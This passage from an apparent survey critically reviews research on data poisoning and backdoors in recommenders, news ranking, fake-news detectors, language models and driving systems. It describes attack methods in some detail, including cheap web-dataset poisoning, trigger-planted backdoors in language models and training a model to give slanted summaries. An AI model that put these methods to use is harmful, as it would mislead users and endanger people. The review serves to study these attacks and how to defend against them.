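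Most of the effect comes from pairing the trigger with the target. On the industrial products, at a poisoning rate of 1%, fake histories that ended in the target without the trigger raised the target's hit ratio in lists of ten by 0.1 percentage points. Inserting the trigger before the target raised it by 43.3 points, although the rest of each history was random. AlignPoison improves on this by choosing the items that precede the trigger. It sends short invented histories to the recommender and keeps those that already lead it to rank the trigger high, favoring items that the recommender often suggests.

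The choice of earlier items matters more when there are fewer fake histories. At 0.5%, AlignPoison achieved a gain of 36.7 points on industrial products, compared with 22.7 for the best alternative. The gains were 21.5 and 15.0 on office products, and 23.2 and 11.3 on short videos. At 1%, AlignPoison's gain on office products was 33.9 points, compared with 33.5 when the earlier items were chosen at random. The attacker also needs a recommender that answers queries about made-up histories, and a shop that shows recommendations only to logged-in customers would not readily provide one.

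All these gains apply only to users whose latest item is the trigger. If that is one user in 200, a gain of 36.7 points puts the target in front of about 0.18% of all users at any one time. These may be the users an attacker wants to reach, since someone who has just looked at a caliper is more likely than most people to need a clamp.

Attackers can exploit federated learning to target users by their habits. In a federated recommender, phones send gradients, including gradients for the numbers that describe each item. Yan and colleagues describe a model-level poisoning attack in which the attacker controls a few phones and picks some items typical of the intended victims, such as medications and canes for older people. Each malicious phone creates two groups of fake users, one with these items and one with random items, and adjusts them so that the groups are clearly different. It then sends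 gradients that move the target item towards the first group and away from the second.

On MovieLens-1M, about six malicious phones, 0.1% of the total, put the target film in the top five recommendations for everyone in the target group and for 3.8% of other users. Two older attacks reached every user, both inside and outside the target group. With lists of ten, the attack was less selective, and on the Steam games data 58% of users outside the group saw the target.

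The percentages also don't show how small the target groups were. On the smallest dataset, which has 943 users, most of the published figures are consistent with a target group of seven people and 935 others. If so, the attack reached all seven, along with 59 people it was supposed to avoid. The attack strongly favours the target group, but most of the people who see the item are outside it.

Yan and colleagues give health supplements for older people, online gambling and political messages for swing voters as possible uses of the attack. Their data contain only films and games, so the experiments cannot show whether an attacker could identify older people by their purchases, or whether those people would buy the supplements. The results do suggest that a platform could overlook the harm. On MovieLens-1M, the recommender's ordinary accuracy was 7.83% without the attack and 7.85% with it,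 so a company that watched only the average would see nothing wrong. Honest sellers would also lose, because each place the target gains in a list is taken from another item.

Xie and colleagues tried to aim their attacks at the 1,705 women in their MovieLens-1M data. Before any attack, the hit ratio for popular target films on the WRMF recommender was 3.2 points higher among women than among men, and the best attack widened the gap to 7.3 points. For unpopular target films, the gap stayed below one point.

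### Users who react

The hit ratio measures exposure at one moment. On a real platform, people react to what they see and the system responds to their reactions. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, simulate this with language-model agents that browse a social feed and like posts. The feed ranks each post by

score = similarity to the user's profile × (1 + average similarity to the last five posts the user liked)

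The attacker writes planted posts in five stages. Posts in the first stage are close to the user's stated interests, and those in each later stage are further away but still similar to the stage before. Suppose a planted post from a late stage has a similarity of 0.70 to the profile and an ordinary post has 0.80. If the agent has liked nothing yet, the ordinary post ranks higher. But if the agent has just liked five planted posts from the preceding stage, the new planted post might have an average similarity of 0.95 to them and the ordinary post 0.60. The scores then become 1.365 and 1.28, so the planted post ranks higher. The change builds up in the user's record of likes. No model is retrained, so this is not poisoning in the strict sense.

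Xing and colleagues ran the simulation for 50 user profiles, with 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted ones. In each of 400 rounds, the agent saw ten posts drawn at random from the 100 with the highest scores. Final-stage posts first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds, depending on which of six language models the agent used. Between 48 and 68 of the planted posts became candidates for the feed even though they would have been excluded if posts were selected only by similarity to the profile.

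The setting favours the attacker. One post in eleven is planted and written for the particular user. The simulator also removes posts that the agent has already liked, which lets lower-ranked ones move up over time. The gradual approach was also less necessary than the theory implies. When the researchers planted only the final stage, its posts still reached 40 of the 50 users, and adding earlier stages raised this to all 50.

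Xing and colleagues are interested in the agents themselves because some people now let such software run their social media accounts. They repeated the test with OpenClaw, a personal assistant of this kind, and planted posts again made up a large part of the feed. The simulation is much weaker evidence about people than about agents. It can show how a ranking formula affects someone who likes a given share of certain posts, but not what share a person would like. Given the same profiles and the same pool of posts, agents based on Llama 3.1 liked 3.9% of the ordinary posts they saw and those based on Qwen 3.5 liked 16.2%, and the experiment provides no way to tell which is closer to human behaviour. The agents in the main runs had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not notice that the feed was becoming repetitive. They also kept scrolling for all 400 rounds, when a bored person would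 have left. A like from an agent also does not show whether a person would have believed the post.

Real users can also influence a recommender on purpose. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) studies fans who promote a song by agreeing where to place it in their own playlists. A music recommender that trains on playlists learns which songs tend to follow which, much as the generative recommender learned to follow a caliper with a clamp. The accounts are genuine and the fans want other people to hear the song, though other musicians lose the places in recommendations that it gains. The fans' coordination is technically hard to distinguish from a promotion attack, because in both cases a group arranges training data to get a particular output. The two differ in whether the people behind the accounts are real and whose interests they serve,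 and playlists don't record either.

### Limits of the design

These experiments use old data. The ratings in MovieLens-1M, for example, come from people who joined the site in 2000. Researchers also tend to remove users and items with little activity before running an experiment. Mao and colleagues drop those with fewer than five interactions, and Xie and colleagues require at least ten or fifteen in two of their datasets. This filtering removes most new products, which are the most exposed to a few fake ratings.

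These experiments also train the poisoned recommender only once, so they cannot show whether the promotion would last in a shop that retrains as new records arrive. If customers ignored the promoted item, later training might push it back down. If they clicked on it, their genuine clicks would reinforce the fake ones, and the promotion could continue after the fake accounts were removed.

As in most poisoning experiments, the researchers insert the false data themselves. Mao and colleagues list what this leaves out, including the cost of registering accounts, bot detection and checks on the timing of activity. Several of these studies run a detector over the finished profiles, but this does not test whether anyone could have created the accounts. Attempts on live sites are better evidence on that point.

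None of the experiments measures harm. To measure it, researchers would need to know what each person bought after seeing the manipulated list, what the same person would have bought otherwise, and how much worse the first purchase was. Public datasets cannot provide this information because the people who gave the ratings never saw the manipulated lists.

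## Laboratory experiments on news ranking and language models

Because new stories have few clicks, news recommenders rely more on text than film and book recommenders do. A typical system turns the words of each headline into a list of numbers, combines the lists for the headlines a reader has clicked, and scores a new article by how well its list matches the combined one. An attacker can therefore change the ranking by editing text as well as by adding fake users. The experiments on news ranking below all use MIND, a public dataset of six weeks of clicks on Microsoft's news site.

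### Changing words in the news

*Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on News Recommendation System by Content Perturbation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack, TDP-CP, that promotes a target article by altering the headlines of other articles that people have already clicked. It poisons the training data without adding fake users or clicks. For example, if the target is a story about an electric car and many football fans have clicked on a headline about a stadium, the attacker replaces "stadium" with "battery". When the site retrains its recommender, those fans appear to have read about batteries, and the car story moves up their lists.

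The attacker also wants to avoid notice, so each edit has an "exposure risk":

risk of one edit = share of users who clicked the article + distance between the old and new words

Both terms run from 0 to 1. The distance is calculated from a standard set of word vectors, in which words with related meanings are close together. Editing a popular article affects more click histories, but more people could notice the change. The attacker looks for edits that raise the target's ranking most while keeping the total risk within a set limit.

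The main experiments allowed up to 30 edits and a total risk of 40. The risk limit was loose: replacing a word with an unrelated one, in an article that a tenth of users had clicked, adds about 0.6 to the risk, so 30 such edits would add only 18. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether editors or readers would notice the altered headlines.

A software agent learned by trial and error which article to edit and which word to replace. Retraining a recommender after each trial would have taken about a minute, so the researchers used influence functions, as Fang and colleagues did for fake ratings, to estimate the effect in less than 1.5 seconds. They measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, the average over users of 1 divided by the target's position. A target scores 0.33 if it ranks third for every user, or if it ranks first for a third of users and far down the list for the rest.

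On NRMS, a widely used neural news recommender, the attack raised the average score from 0.163 to 0.328. Random edits raised it to 0.176, and a simple rule that chose the edits that looked most effective raised it to 0.252. The attack also raised the score on two other recommenders, from 0.187 to 0.291 and from 0.152 to 0.290. These averages cover all 500 target articles, including those used to train the agent, so the gain might be smaller for new targets. The attacker must also know every user's click history and be able to edit other people's headlines, so the attack is better suited to someone with access to the platform's database than to an outside propagandist.

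An ordinary publisher can edit only its own stories. *LANCE* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a publisher that rewrites the article it wants to promote so that it ranks higher. The recommender is already trained and does not change, so this is an evasion attack, not poisoning. Its effect ends when the site removes the article, whereas the effect of TDP-CP stays in the recommender until the site retrains it on clean headlines.

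Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,000 articles in five writing styles, three moods and six author personas. They checked which versions rose into the top of the rankings and which did not, then trained a smaller language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to prefer the successful kind. The trained model then rewrote 300 later articles without any information about how they ranked.

On a recommender called NAML, the average position of the 300 articles improved from 21,001 to 18,125. Readers don't scroll that far, so a more useful measure is how often the articles appeared in readers' top 50. This rose 2.7-fold on NAML, nearly fourfold on NRMS and about twofold on a third system, LSTUR. The ranking feedback seems to have been essential, because when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o and two other language models for more attractive versions, the average position got worse on all three recommenders.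 A model trained on feedback from one recommender helped less on another, where it improved the average position by about 400 to 1,400 places, compared with roughly 1,400 to 2,900 on the recommender it had trained for.

Negative and neutral rewrites succeeded more often than positive ones, whereas earlier attacks on shopping recommenders had relied on positive words. Zhao and colleagues suggest that bad news attracts clicks because it makes people curious. But no readers saw the rewrites, so curiosity could have affected the results only through the 2019 clicks used to train the recommenders.

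The example that illustrates the method changes the original meaning, which the rewrites are supposed to keep. It turns a headline saying that a study suggests moderate coffee drinking may benefit the heart into one saying that coffee can save your heart. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge which of three texts best preserved the meaning of an original, and it chose their rewrites most often. This was a weak test, because the other two texts were an older attack's rewrite and a random article from the same category.

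### False updates from readers' phones

In *UA-FedRec*, Yi, Yao and colleagues (2022) carried out an untargeted model-level poisoning attack on a federated news recommender, using false updates that made recommendations worse for everyone.

The false updates do three things. First, they push the part of the model that represents readers in the wrong direction. The attacker averages the honest updates from the phones under their control, giving a value μ for each parameter, and measures how much those updates vary, σ. Each malicious phone then sends

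μ − λ × (sign of μ) × σ

With λ = 3, the setting in most of the experiments, every number in a malicious update lies three standard deviations from the average, on the side that opposes honest learning. That is far enough to do damage but close enough to look like an update from an unusual reader. Second, the updates teach the model that similar articles are different and that different articles are similar, so a guide to console games might end up next to a report on a war. Third, each malicious phone reports more training data than it has, because the server gives more weight to phones with more data. On MIND, the malicious phones reported 12 samples each, when the average was about 3.

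Yi and colleagues let the attacker control 1% of the phones. The server picked 50 phones per round, so about 40% of rounds included at least one malicious phone. Accuracy is usually measured as the chance that the model scores an article the reader clicked above one the reader ignored. Guessing would score 50%. The attack reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 55.8% on NRMS and to 54.3% on LSTUR, removing about two-thirds and three-quarters, respectively, of the models' advantage over guessing. On a second dataset, from Microsoft's news app, accuracy fell from about 65% to 59%.

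Three attacks that changed only the data on the same share of phones had no measurable effect. The equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues does not cover deep networks in general, so this result doesn't contradict it. Defences that limit the influence of unusual updates themselves reduced accuracy. Taking the median of the updates instead of their average lowered the accuracy of NRMS to 56.1% without an attack, about as large a loss as the attack caused. Discarding updates far from the others lowered accuracy by only one point without an attack, but accuracy under attack still fell to 60.3%.

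### Fake-news detectors that keep learning

Platforms can also use a model to decide which stories to label or demote as false. Such a detector has to be updated as the news changes, and every update gives an attacker another chance. *Adversarial Data Poisoning for Fake News Detection* (Siciliano, Maiano and colleagues, 2023) examines an attacker who wants the detector to classify a particular true article as fake. The attacker cannot alter the article, so they add other items to the training data.

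They compared two ways of doing this. One adds items that the detector classifies very confidently, but gives them the wrong label. The other adds exact copies of the target with the wrong label. They tested both on logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of an item's features into a probability that the item is fake. The simplest version has a single boundary between true and fake, and it took fewer of the confidently classified items than copies to move that boundary past the target. A version with an extra squared term could fit the confidently classified items to their wrong labels and still classify the target correctly, but the copies made it misclassify the target.

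Each "article" in the experiment was a single number between 0 and 1, not real news, and counted as fake or true depending on which side of 0.5 it fell. The experiment shows that a more flexible model can resist one attack and be vulnerable to another, but it cannot show how many false items would discredit a real report. The attack also needs wrong labels, so a detector that learns from readers' complaints would be exposed to it, while one that learns from professional fact-checkers would probably be much less so.

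Some detectors judge a rumour partly by how it spreads. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, describe backdoors that make a rumour detector fail when a story spreads in a pattern the attacker has chosen. Coordinated accounts could produce such a pattern without changing the story's wording.

### Getting text into the training data

Most poisoning experiments assume that an attacker can get false material into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated what that would cost. They examined ten datasets that list web addresses for images and looked for addresses on expired domains, which anyone can buy. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large datasets, or about 40,000 of the 400 million images in the smaller one. For $1,000, a buyer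 could have controlled 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

These prices apply to pictures, and the buyer could not change the captions. The second attack is more relevant to news. Developers often train language models on periodic copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in the copy. But the copying process visits articles in a predictable order, and an attacker who edits a page just before it is copied gets the false text into the copy even if a volunteer removes it soon afterwards.

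Carlini and colleagues did not poison the datasets and knew of no real attack on data of this kind. They warned the maintainers, and six of the ten image datasets adopted the cryptographic hashes they recommended. For Wikipedia, they proposed copying pages in random order or waiting long enough for moderators to undo bad edits. Their work shows that poisoned data could be inserted cheaply, at least until these fixes. To have an effect, propaganda sites would still have to change what live chatbots tell people.

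### How many documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size tested, even though the larger models trained on more text. Researchers had previously expressed the amount of poisoned data needed as a percentage of the training data, which would mean that larger models require more poisoned documents.

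Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The researchers trained 72 models, three for each combination tested of model size, amount of clean text and number of poisoned documents (100, 250 or 500). They then added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured how much it increased the perplexity, or unpredictability, of each model's continuation. An increase of 50 meant visible nonsense. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents the increase exceeded 200, but 100 did not plant a working backdoor.

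The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016% of the text used to train the largest model. An earlier study of the same attack had assumed a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the largest model's training text would have included about 155,000 poisoned documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues note that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

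The implanted behaviour was very narrow, since the models only produced gibberish after a phrase that ordinary users would not type. They did not learn a false belief, slant a summary or favour a candidate, and anyone who triggered the backdoor would immediately notice a fault. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without first turning the models into assistants. Nothing else in the training data conflicts with a rare trigger, whereas many accurate reports would conflict with a false claim about an election. The experiment does not show how many poisoned documents it would take to implant such a claim.

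A few smaller experiments tested other behaviours. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. In another, Souly and colleagues poisoned the later training that teaches an assistant to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied with them when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples mattered most in this experiment too.

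It is also uncertain how far the count stays constant as training data grows. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, but Carlini and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 500 billion parameters would ideally need 11 trillion, about 42 times as many.

### Slanted summaries and edited facts

An attacker who trains a model and then gives it away can aim for something subtler than gibberish. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, described "spun" models, such as a summariser that slants its summaries of any text about a chosen subject. Fendley and colleagues call the general idea a meta-task. Instead of specifying the words the model should produce, the attacker supplies a function φ that scores the output for some quality, such as whether it contains an insult. For a spun summariser, φ might measure how favourable the summary is to a certain politician.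 In its simplest form, the training would then minimise

ordinary summary error + λ × (1 − φ), with the second term applied only to texts that name the politician

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up for slant. If λ is small, the summaries stay fluent and mostly faithful, and a test on articles about other subjects would show nothing unusual. Fact-checking may not expose a slanted summary either, because the model can slant it by omitting facts, without including any false sentences.

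Attackers can also implant one false fact by editing a model's weights. They find the weights that most affect the answer to a certain question and change them without training the model on new documents. PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration by the company Mithril Security, used such an edit to make an open language model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon.

Changing one of a language model's answers doesn't necessarily change its related answers. A model might credit Gagarin with the first Moon landing and still describe Apollo 11 correctly. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) notes that researchers have built benchmarks to test whether an edited fact carries over to related questions and those that take several steps of reasoning. The paper's own experiments run similar tests on false facts that a model learns from documents.

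### From false answers to false decisions

Tian and Rizoiu gave eight language models further training on text that included 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. Matching models received the same text with the true capitals. The training used no trigger. The researchers then tested directly whether each model rated the false capital as a more likely completion than the true one in five kinds of sentence. They also tested each model in a game in which the model's knowledge determined a decision.

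In the game, a board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false capital. The model, which cannot see the board, answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the seven answers, so only the model's answers can change the choice. Any two cities require different answers to exactly four questions, so the rule can correct a single mistake.

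| Model | False capital preferred in direct test, after false training | False capital chosen in game, after true → false training | Correct choices in game, after true → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
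| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

In the direct test, the false capital was preferred in 95.8% to 100% of cases. In the game, false training raised the share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. An attack success rate based on direct questions would therefore greatly overstate how often the attack succeeded in this kind of decision.

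The game's rules explain part of the gap, because the false capital can beat the true one only if the model follows the false fact on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two with a tie-break. But the gap already appeared in the individual answers. On a single separating question, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false side on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on true statements. The models had learned to complete a sentence about France, but applied that knowledge only some of the time when the question took a different form.

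Counting only the false choices would understate the damage. After false training, Gemma-2-9B's correct choices fell by 26.4 points, while its false choices rose by only 10.3 points. The rest of the drop went to other wrong cities. If a model answers two separating questions according to the false fact and makes an unrelated mistake on another, its answers can fit a third city better than either capital.

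A model can also pass the direct test and still decide wrongly. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training turned a correct choice into the false capital. Between two models trained on true statements, such switches occurred on an average of only three boards. In these 15 cases, the preference for the true capital had almost disappeared, which a test that records only the top-ranked answer cannot detect.

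General exams were no better at exposing the poisoning. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 questions in many subjects, fell by 4.4 points after training on the false capitals, but it fell by nearly as much after training on the true ones. The difference of 0.3 points could easily be chance.

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to correct the models by training them on the true capitals. In one experiment, where false statements had replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but chose correctly in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking a card at random. Models that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. The models trained on false statements rarely chose the false capital after correction, so they were not simply repeating what they had learned earlier. Their yes-or-no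 answers had become almost uninformative. The result comes from one model and three runs, and it depends on how the false statements were introduced. When they had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

### The bushfire posts

Capitals are easy to score but are not news, so Tian and Rizoiu used a real case, Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 in which people claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police said that 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and that only 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

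The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, on corrected versions of those passages, or on unrelated text. The passages totalled only about 4,500 tokens, but they made up 1.76% of the training text in this last stage, a far higher share than in the study of 250 documents. The researchers ran each kind of training three times, and each resulting model answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings on the fires. None of the requests contained the false claim, and ten did not mention arson.

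Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text and 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts. The three runs on the misleading posts produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12 each. The claims were most common in answers to requests for a public briefing, appearing in seven of nine. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the original figure of 183 arrests. Others mentioned 13, 18 or 133, so a fact-checker who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

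A further experiment tested the effects of the number and the wording separately. The researchers wrote passages that gave either the correct figure of 24 or an inflated 183, and that described either "arrests for arson" or charges over allegedly deliberate fires. Passages with the arrest wording led to false claims of arrests in 7 of 12 answers when the number was 24, and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. Passages with the charges wording led to no such claims with either number. In this case, the wording led to the false claims, and the number made little difference.

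The misleading posts still worsened decisions that depended on the number. Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people had faced charges for deliberate fires, then checked whether each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure exceeds neither. As training continued, the models trained on misleading posts gave the false figure of 183 less often, falling from 22 of 48 replies to 3. But they gave other large numbers instead, and wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The control models had 68 wrong results after training on unrelated text and 48 after training on the corrected posts. No model in any group gave the right number at the end, so a newsroom that relied on any of these models for the figure would often have been wrong even without the misleading posts.

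## Dataset, simulator and road tests of driving systems

Research on backdoors in driving systems began with photographs of traffic signs. For *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network on images of American road signs, including stop signs with a small sticker that were labeled as speed-limit signs. The network still read ordinary signs about as well as an unpoisoned one, but it classified more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network misread a photograph of it. The backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs, after which the trigger still lowered the network's accuracy by about 25%.

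None of these readings controlled a car. Later experiments are closer to real driving, but usually in only one respect. Some use a full-sized car on a real road but only record what the model detects. Others let the poisoned model steer, but in a simulator or on a small robot.

### Lane detection

A lane detector marks points along each lane boundary in a camera image, and the vehicle steers to stay between the boundaries. Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, chose a trigger that anyone could place on a road. It consists of two traffic cones close together in the next lane, one upright and one on its side. The researchers pasted the cones into 20 to 100 of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a public set of highway footage, and redrew the nearby lane boundary so it veered the wrong way.

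Someone checking the labels could notice such a boundary, so they also devised a version in which the labels look correct. It exploits the way training software shrinks images. The software may compute each pixel of the small image from only a few pixels of the large one, and an attacker can alter just those few. A person then sees a road that bends right, while the network receives a road that bends left and has cones on it. If s₀ is the harmless image and s₁ the one with cones, the attacker looks for an image s* that minimises

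‖s* − s₀‖ + ‖scale(s*) − s₁‖

The left term keeps the planted image looking harmless, and the right term makes it turn into the cone image when the software shrinks it. The attacker has to guess the shrinking method, but 20 of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues examined used one of two common methods.

The experiments measured the angle, within the camera image, between the true direction of travel and the predicted one. With 20 mislabelled images, the cones turned the predicted direction by an average of 16° to 25°, depending on the detector. With 100 images, the range was 21° to 25°. The paper's introduction also gives a success rate of about 96%, but the experiments report angles, so it is unclear what counted as a success.

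Han and colleagues then tried the attack on a Baidu Apollo test car and a small unmanned vehicle. In one demonstration, the small vehicle turned left where the lane bent right and hit roadside trees. This shows that poisoned images can lead to a collision, but the researchers describe examples rather than a series of runs, so readers can't calculate how often it happens.

Because a cone's appearance changes with distance and light, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used mud as the trigger instead in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. Their attack, BadLANE, scatters 900 brown pixels over a small area at a random place in each poisoned image, and a second network adapts the pixels to sun, shadow, rain and snow. In the main experiment, the poisoned detector learned to shift every lane boundary 60 pixels sideways when mud appeared in the image. Against the LaneATT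 detector, the cone attack scored 94.2% with the cones in their usual position, 55.3% when they were moved within the image and 51.4% in simulated sunlight. The mud attack scored 94.4%, 86.5% and 92.0% in the same conditions.

These percentages are the share of lane points, not attempts, that lay within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. Attacks that evidently failed still scored about 53%, possibly because the scoring also counts positions where there is no lane marking to move. For example, a white square used as a trigger against another detector, PolyLaneNet, scored between 52.6% and 52.9% in all nine test conditions. If 53% means no effect, the cones had no effect in sunlight. Rescaling the scores so that 53% becomes zero would lower the average on LaneATT from 70% to 37% for cones and from 93% to 85% for mud.

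Another version, meant to make curved lanes look straight, is even harder to judge. Every attack scored between 86% and 95%, probably because most points on a gentle curve already lie close to a straight line. The new mud trigger did work better in the clearest comparison, a version that makes all lane markings disappear. It scored 91% to 97%, while the older attacks scored 5% to 55%.

The researchers put a poisoned detector on a small robot, which drove at 1 km/h along a straight indoor track. They did 20 runs for each combination of trigger, camera angle and lighting. Mud stickers made the robot leave its lane in 90% to 95% of runs, and dirt on the lens did so in 75% to 85%. With a clean track and lens, it left the lane in 5% to 10% of runs. The robot steered only by the detected lanes, so nothing else could correct the error. Ordinary dirt can also activate this backdoor, so an attacker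 would not need to visit the road but could not choose the victim. A developer who tested the system on muddy roads might discover the fault.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025; later at the CVPR 2026 conference) describes DBALD, an attack designed to make the trigger harder to notice. DBALD calculates how strongly each pixel affects the detector's error, finds the most sensitive patch of road, and uses an image generator to paint mud or a cone there. The attacker must know which detector the developer will use. On LaneATT, careful placement added 0.7 to 5.7 percentage points over random placement, depending on the aim of the attack.

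The researchers also photographed real cones on four closed roads, by day and night. The poisoned detector scored 57% on 100 photographs, and the published test involved no driving. This figure is hard to interpret without an unpoisoned detector's score on the same photographs. On the city-driving dataset CULane, the weakest attacks of the same type scored about 47% against LaneATT, so the real cones may have had only a small effect.

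### Hidden cars and false predictions

LiDAR sensors measure distance with laser pulses and return a cloud of points. A detection network draws a box around each group of points it classifies as a vehicle. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, poisoned such a network by adding a ball to the roofs of cars in the training data and deleting the boxes around those cars. The network learned to ignore any car with such an object on its roof. With a ball of 40 cm radius, it missed 74% of the cars carrying one when the ball's position was random and 92% when the researchers optimised the position. The attack was less effective against two other detection networks, which missed 63% and 83%.

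Anyone checking the labels would easily notice a car without a box, so the researchers also tested a less conspicuous version. They attached the ball to clusters of points that look like a vehicle to the network but not to people. When they asked 50 recruits to find the vehicles in poisoned scans, only 13.5% of the observations identified the fake ones. The detector trained on these scans missed 75% of marked cars.

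On a real road, the researchers drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a black Honda, starting 30 metres away and ending at 5. With a cargo bag on the Honda's roof, the poisoned detectors missed the Honda in 96% of 187 scans, or 94% for the less conspicuous version. With an exercise ball instead, they missed it in 97% and 89% of 130 scans. The test measured only detection, not whether an automated car would have braked.

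The table gives the main results on recorded data. The success rates for lane detection are averages for different detectors.

| | Training data and poisoning rate | Trigger | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | TuSimple, 0.6–2.8% | Two cones | Direction wrong by 19–26° on average | Error of 0.5–2.7°, about the same as without poisoning |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | TuSimple, 10% | Mud | 83–95% of lane points where the attacker wanted them | Accuracy 0.2–2.1 points lower |
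| Liao and colleagues | CULane, 10% | Painted mud | 67–76% success | Accuracy 0.8–3.1 points lower |
| Liao and colleagues | TuSimple, 10% | Painted mud | 81–95% success | Accuracy 0.1–1.5 points lower |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | KITTI street scans, 14% | Ball on a car's roof | 92% of marked cars missed | Share of cars found 7 points lower |

Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2024), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, attacked the prediction stage. Their trigger is a particular way of driving, which makes the poisoned model predict the wrong path for the attacker's car. They tested prediction models on two public datasets of recorded traffic and measured the errors in the predicted paths. Such an error matters only if it changes the planner's choice. Wrongly predicting that a car two lanes away will drift by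 a metre may have no effect, while the same error about a car in the next lane could cause hard braking or a collision.

### Models that answer in words

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which take camera images and a question as input and reply in text. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes BadVLMDriver, an attack that trains such models to respond to everyday objects. The attack made a model recommend sudden acceleration in 92% of cases in which a pedestrian was holding a red balloon. This figure covers only the model's recommendations, which another part of the vehicle would still have to carry out.

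In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a two-part trigger: graffiti on a wall and a question translated from English into another language, such as Chinese. They attacked two versions of a small question-answering model, which they call DriveVLM, using a public set of questions about street scenes. At poisoning rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%, the smaller version gave the attacker's answer in 75%, 85% and 100% of tests, and the larger one in 75%, 95% and 100%. On clean questions, most standard scores for how closely an answer matches a reference answer stayed the same or improved.

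Most of the effect seems to come from the translation. When trained with graffiti as the only trigger, the smaller model gave the attacker's answer in an average of 30% of tests and the larger model in 12%. With only translated questions as the trigger, the averages were 85% and 95%, so adding graffiti did not help the attack on the larger model. All the individual success rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit a test of only 20 triggered questions, where a single answer would change the rate by 5 percentage points.

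The attack is difficult to carry out from the roadside because, although an attacker could paint a wall, the question comes from a passenger or the vehicle's own software. Clean questions almost never set off the backdoor, but this does not show how the model would respond to a Chinese-speaking passenger on a street without graffiti, because the translated question is half of the trigger. The published tests scored the model's answers without connecting it to a vehicle.

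### Other vehicles as triggers

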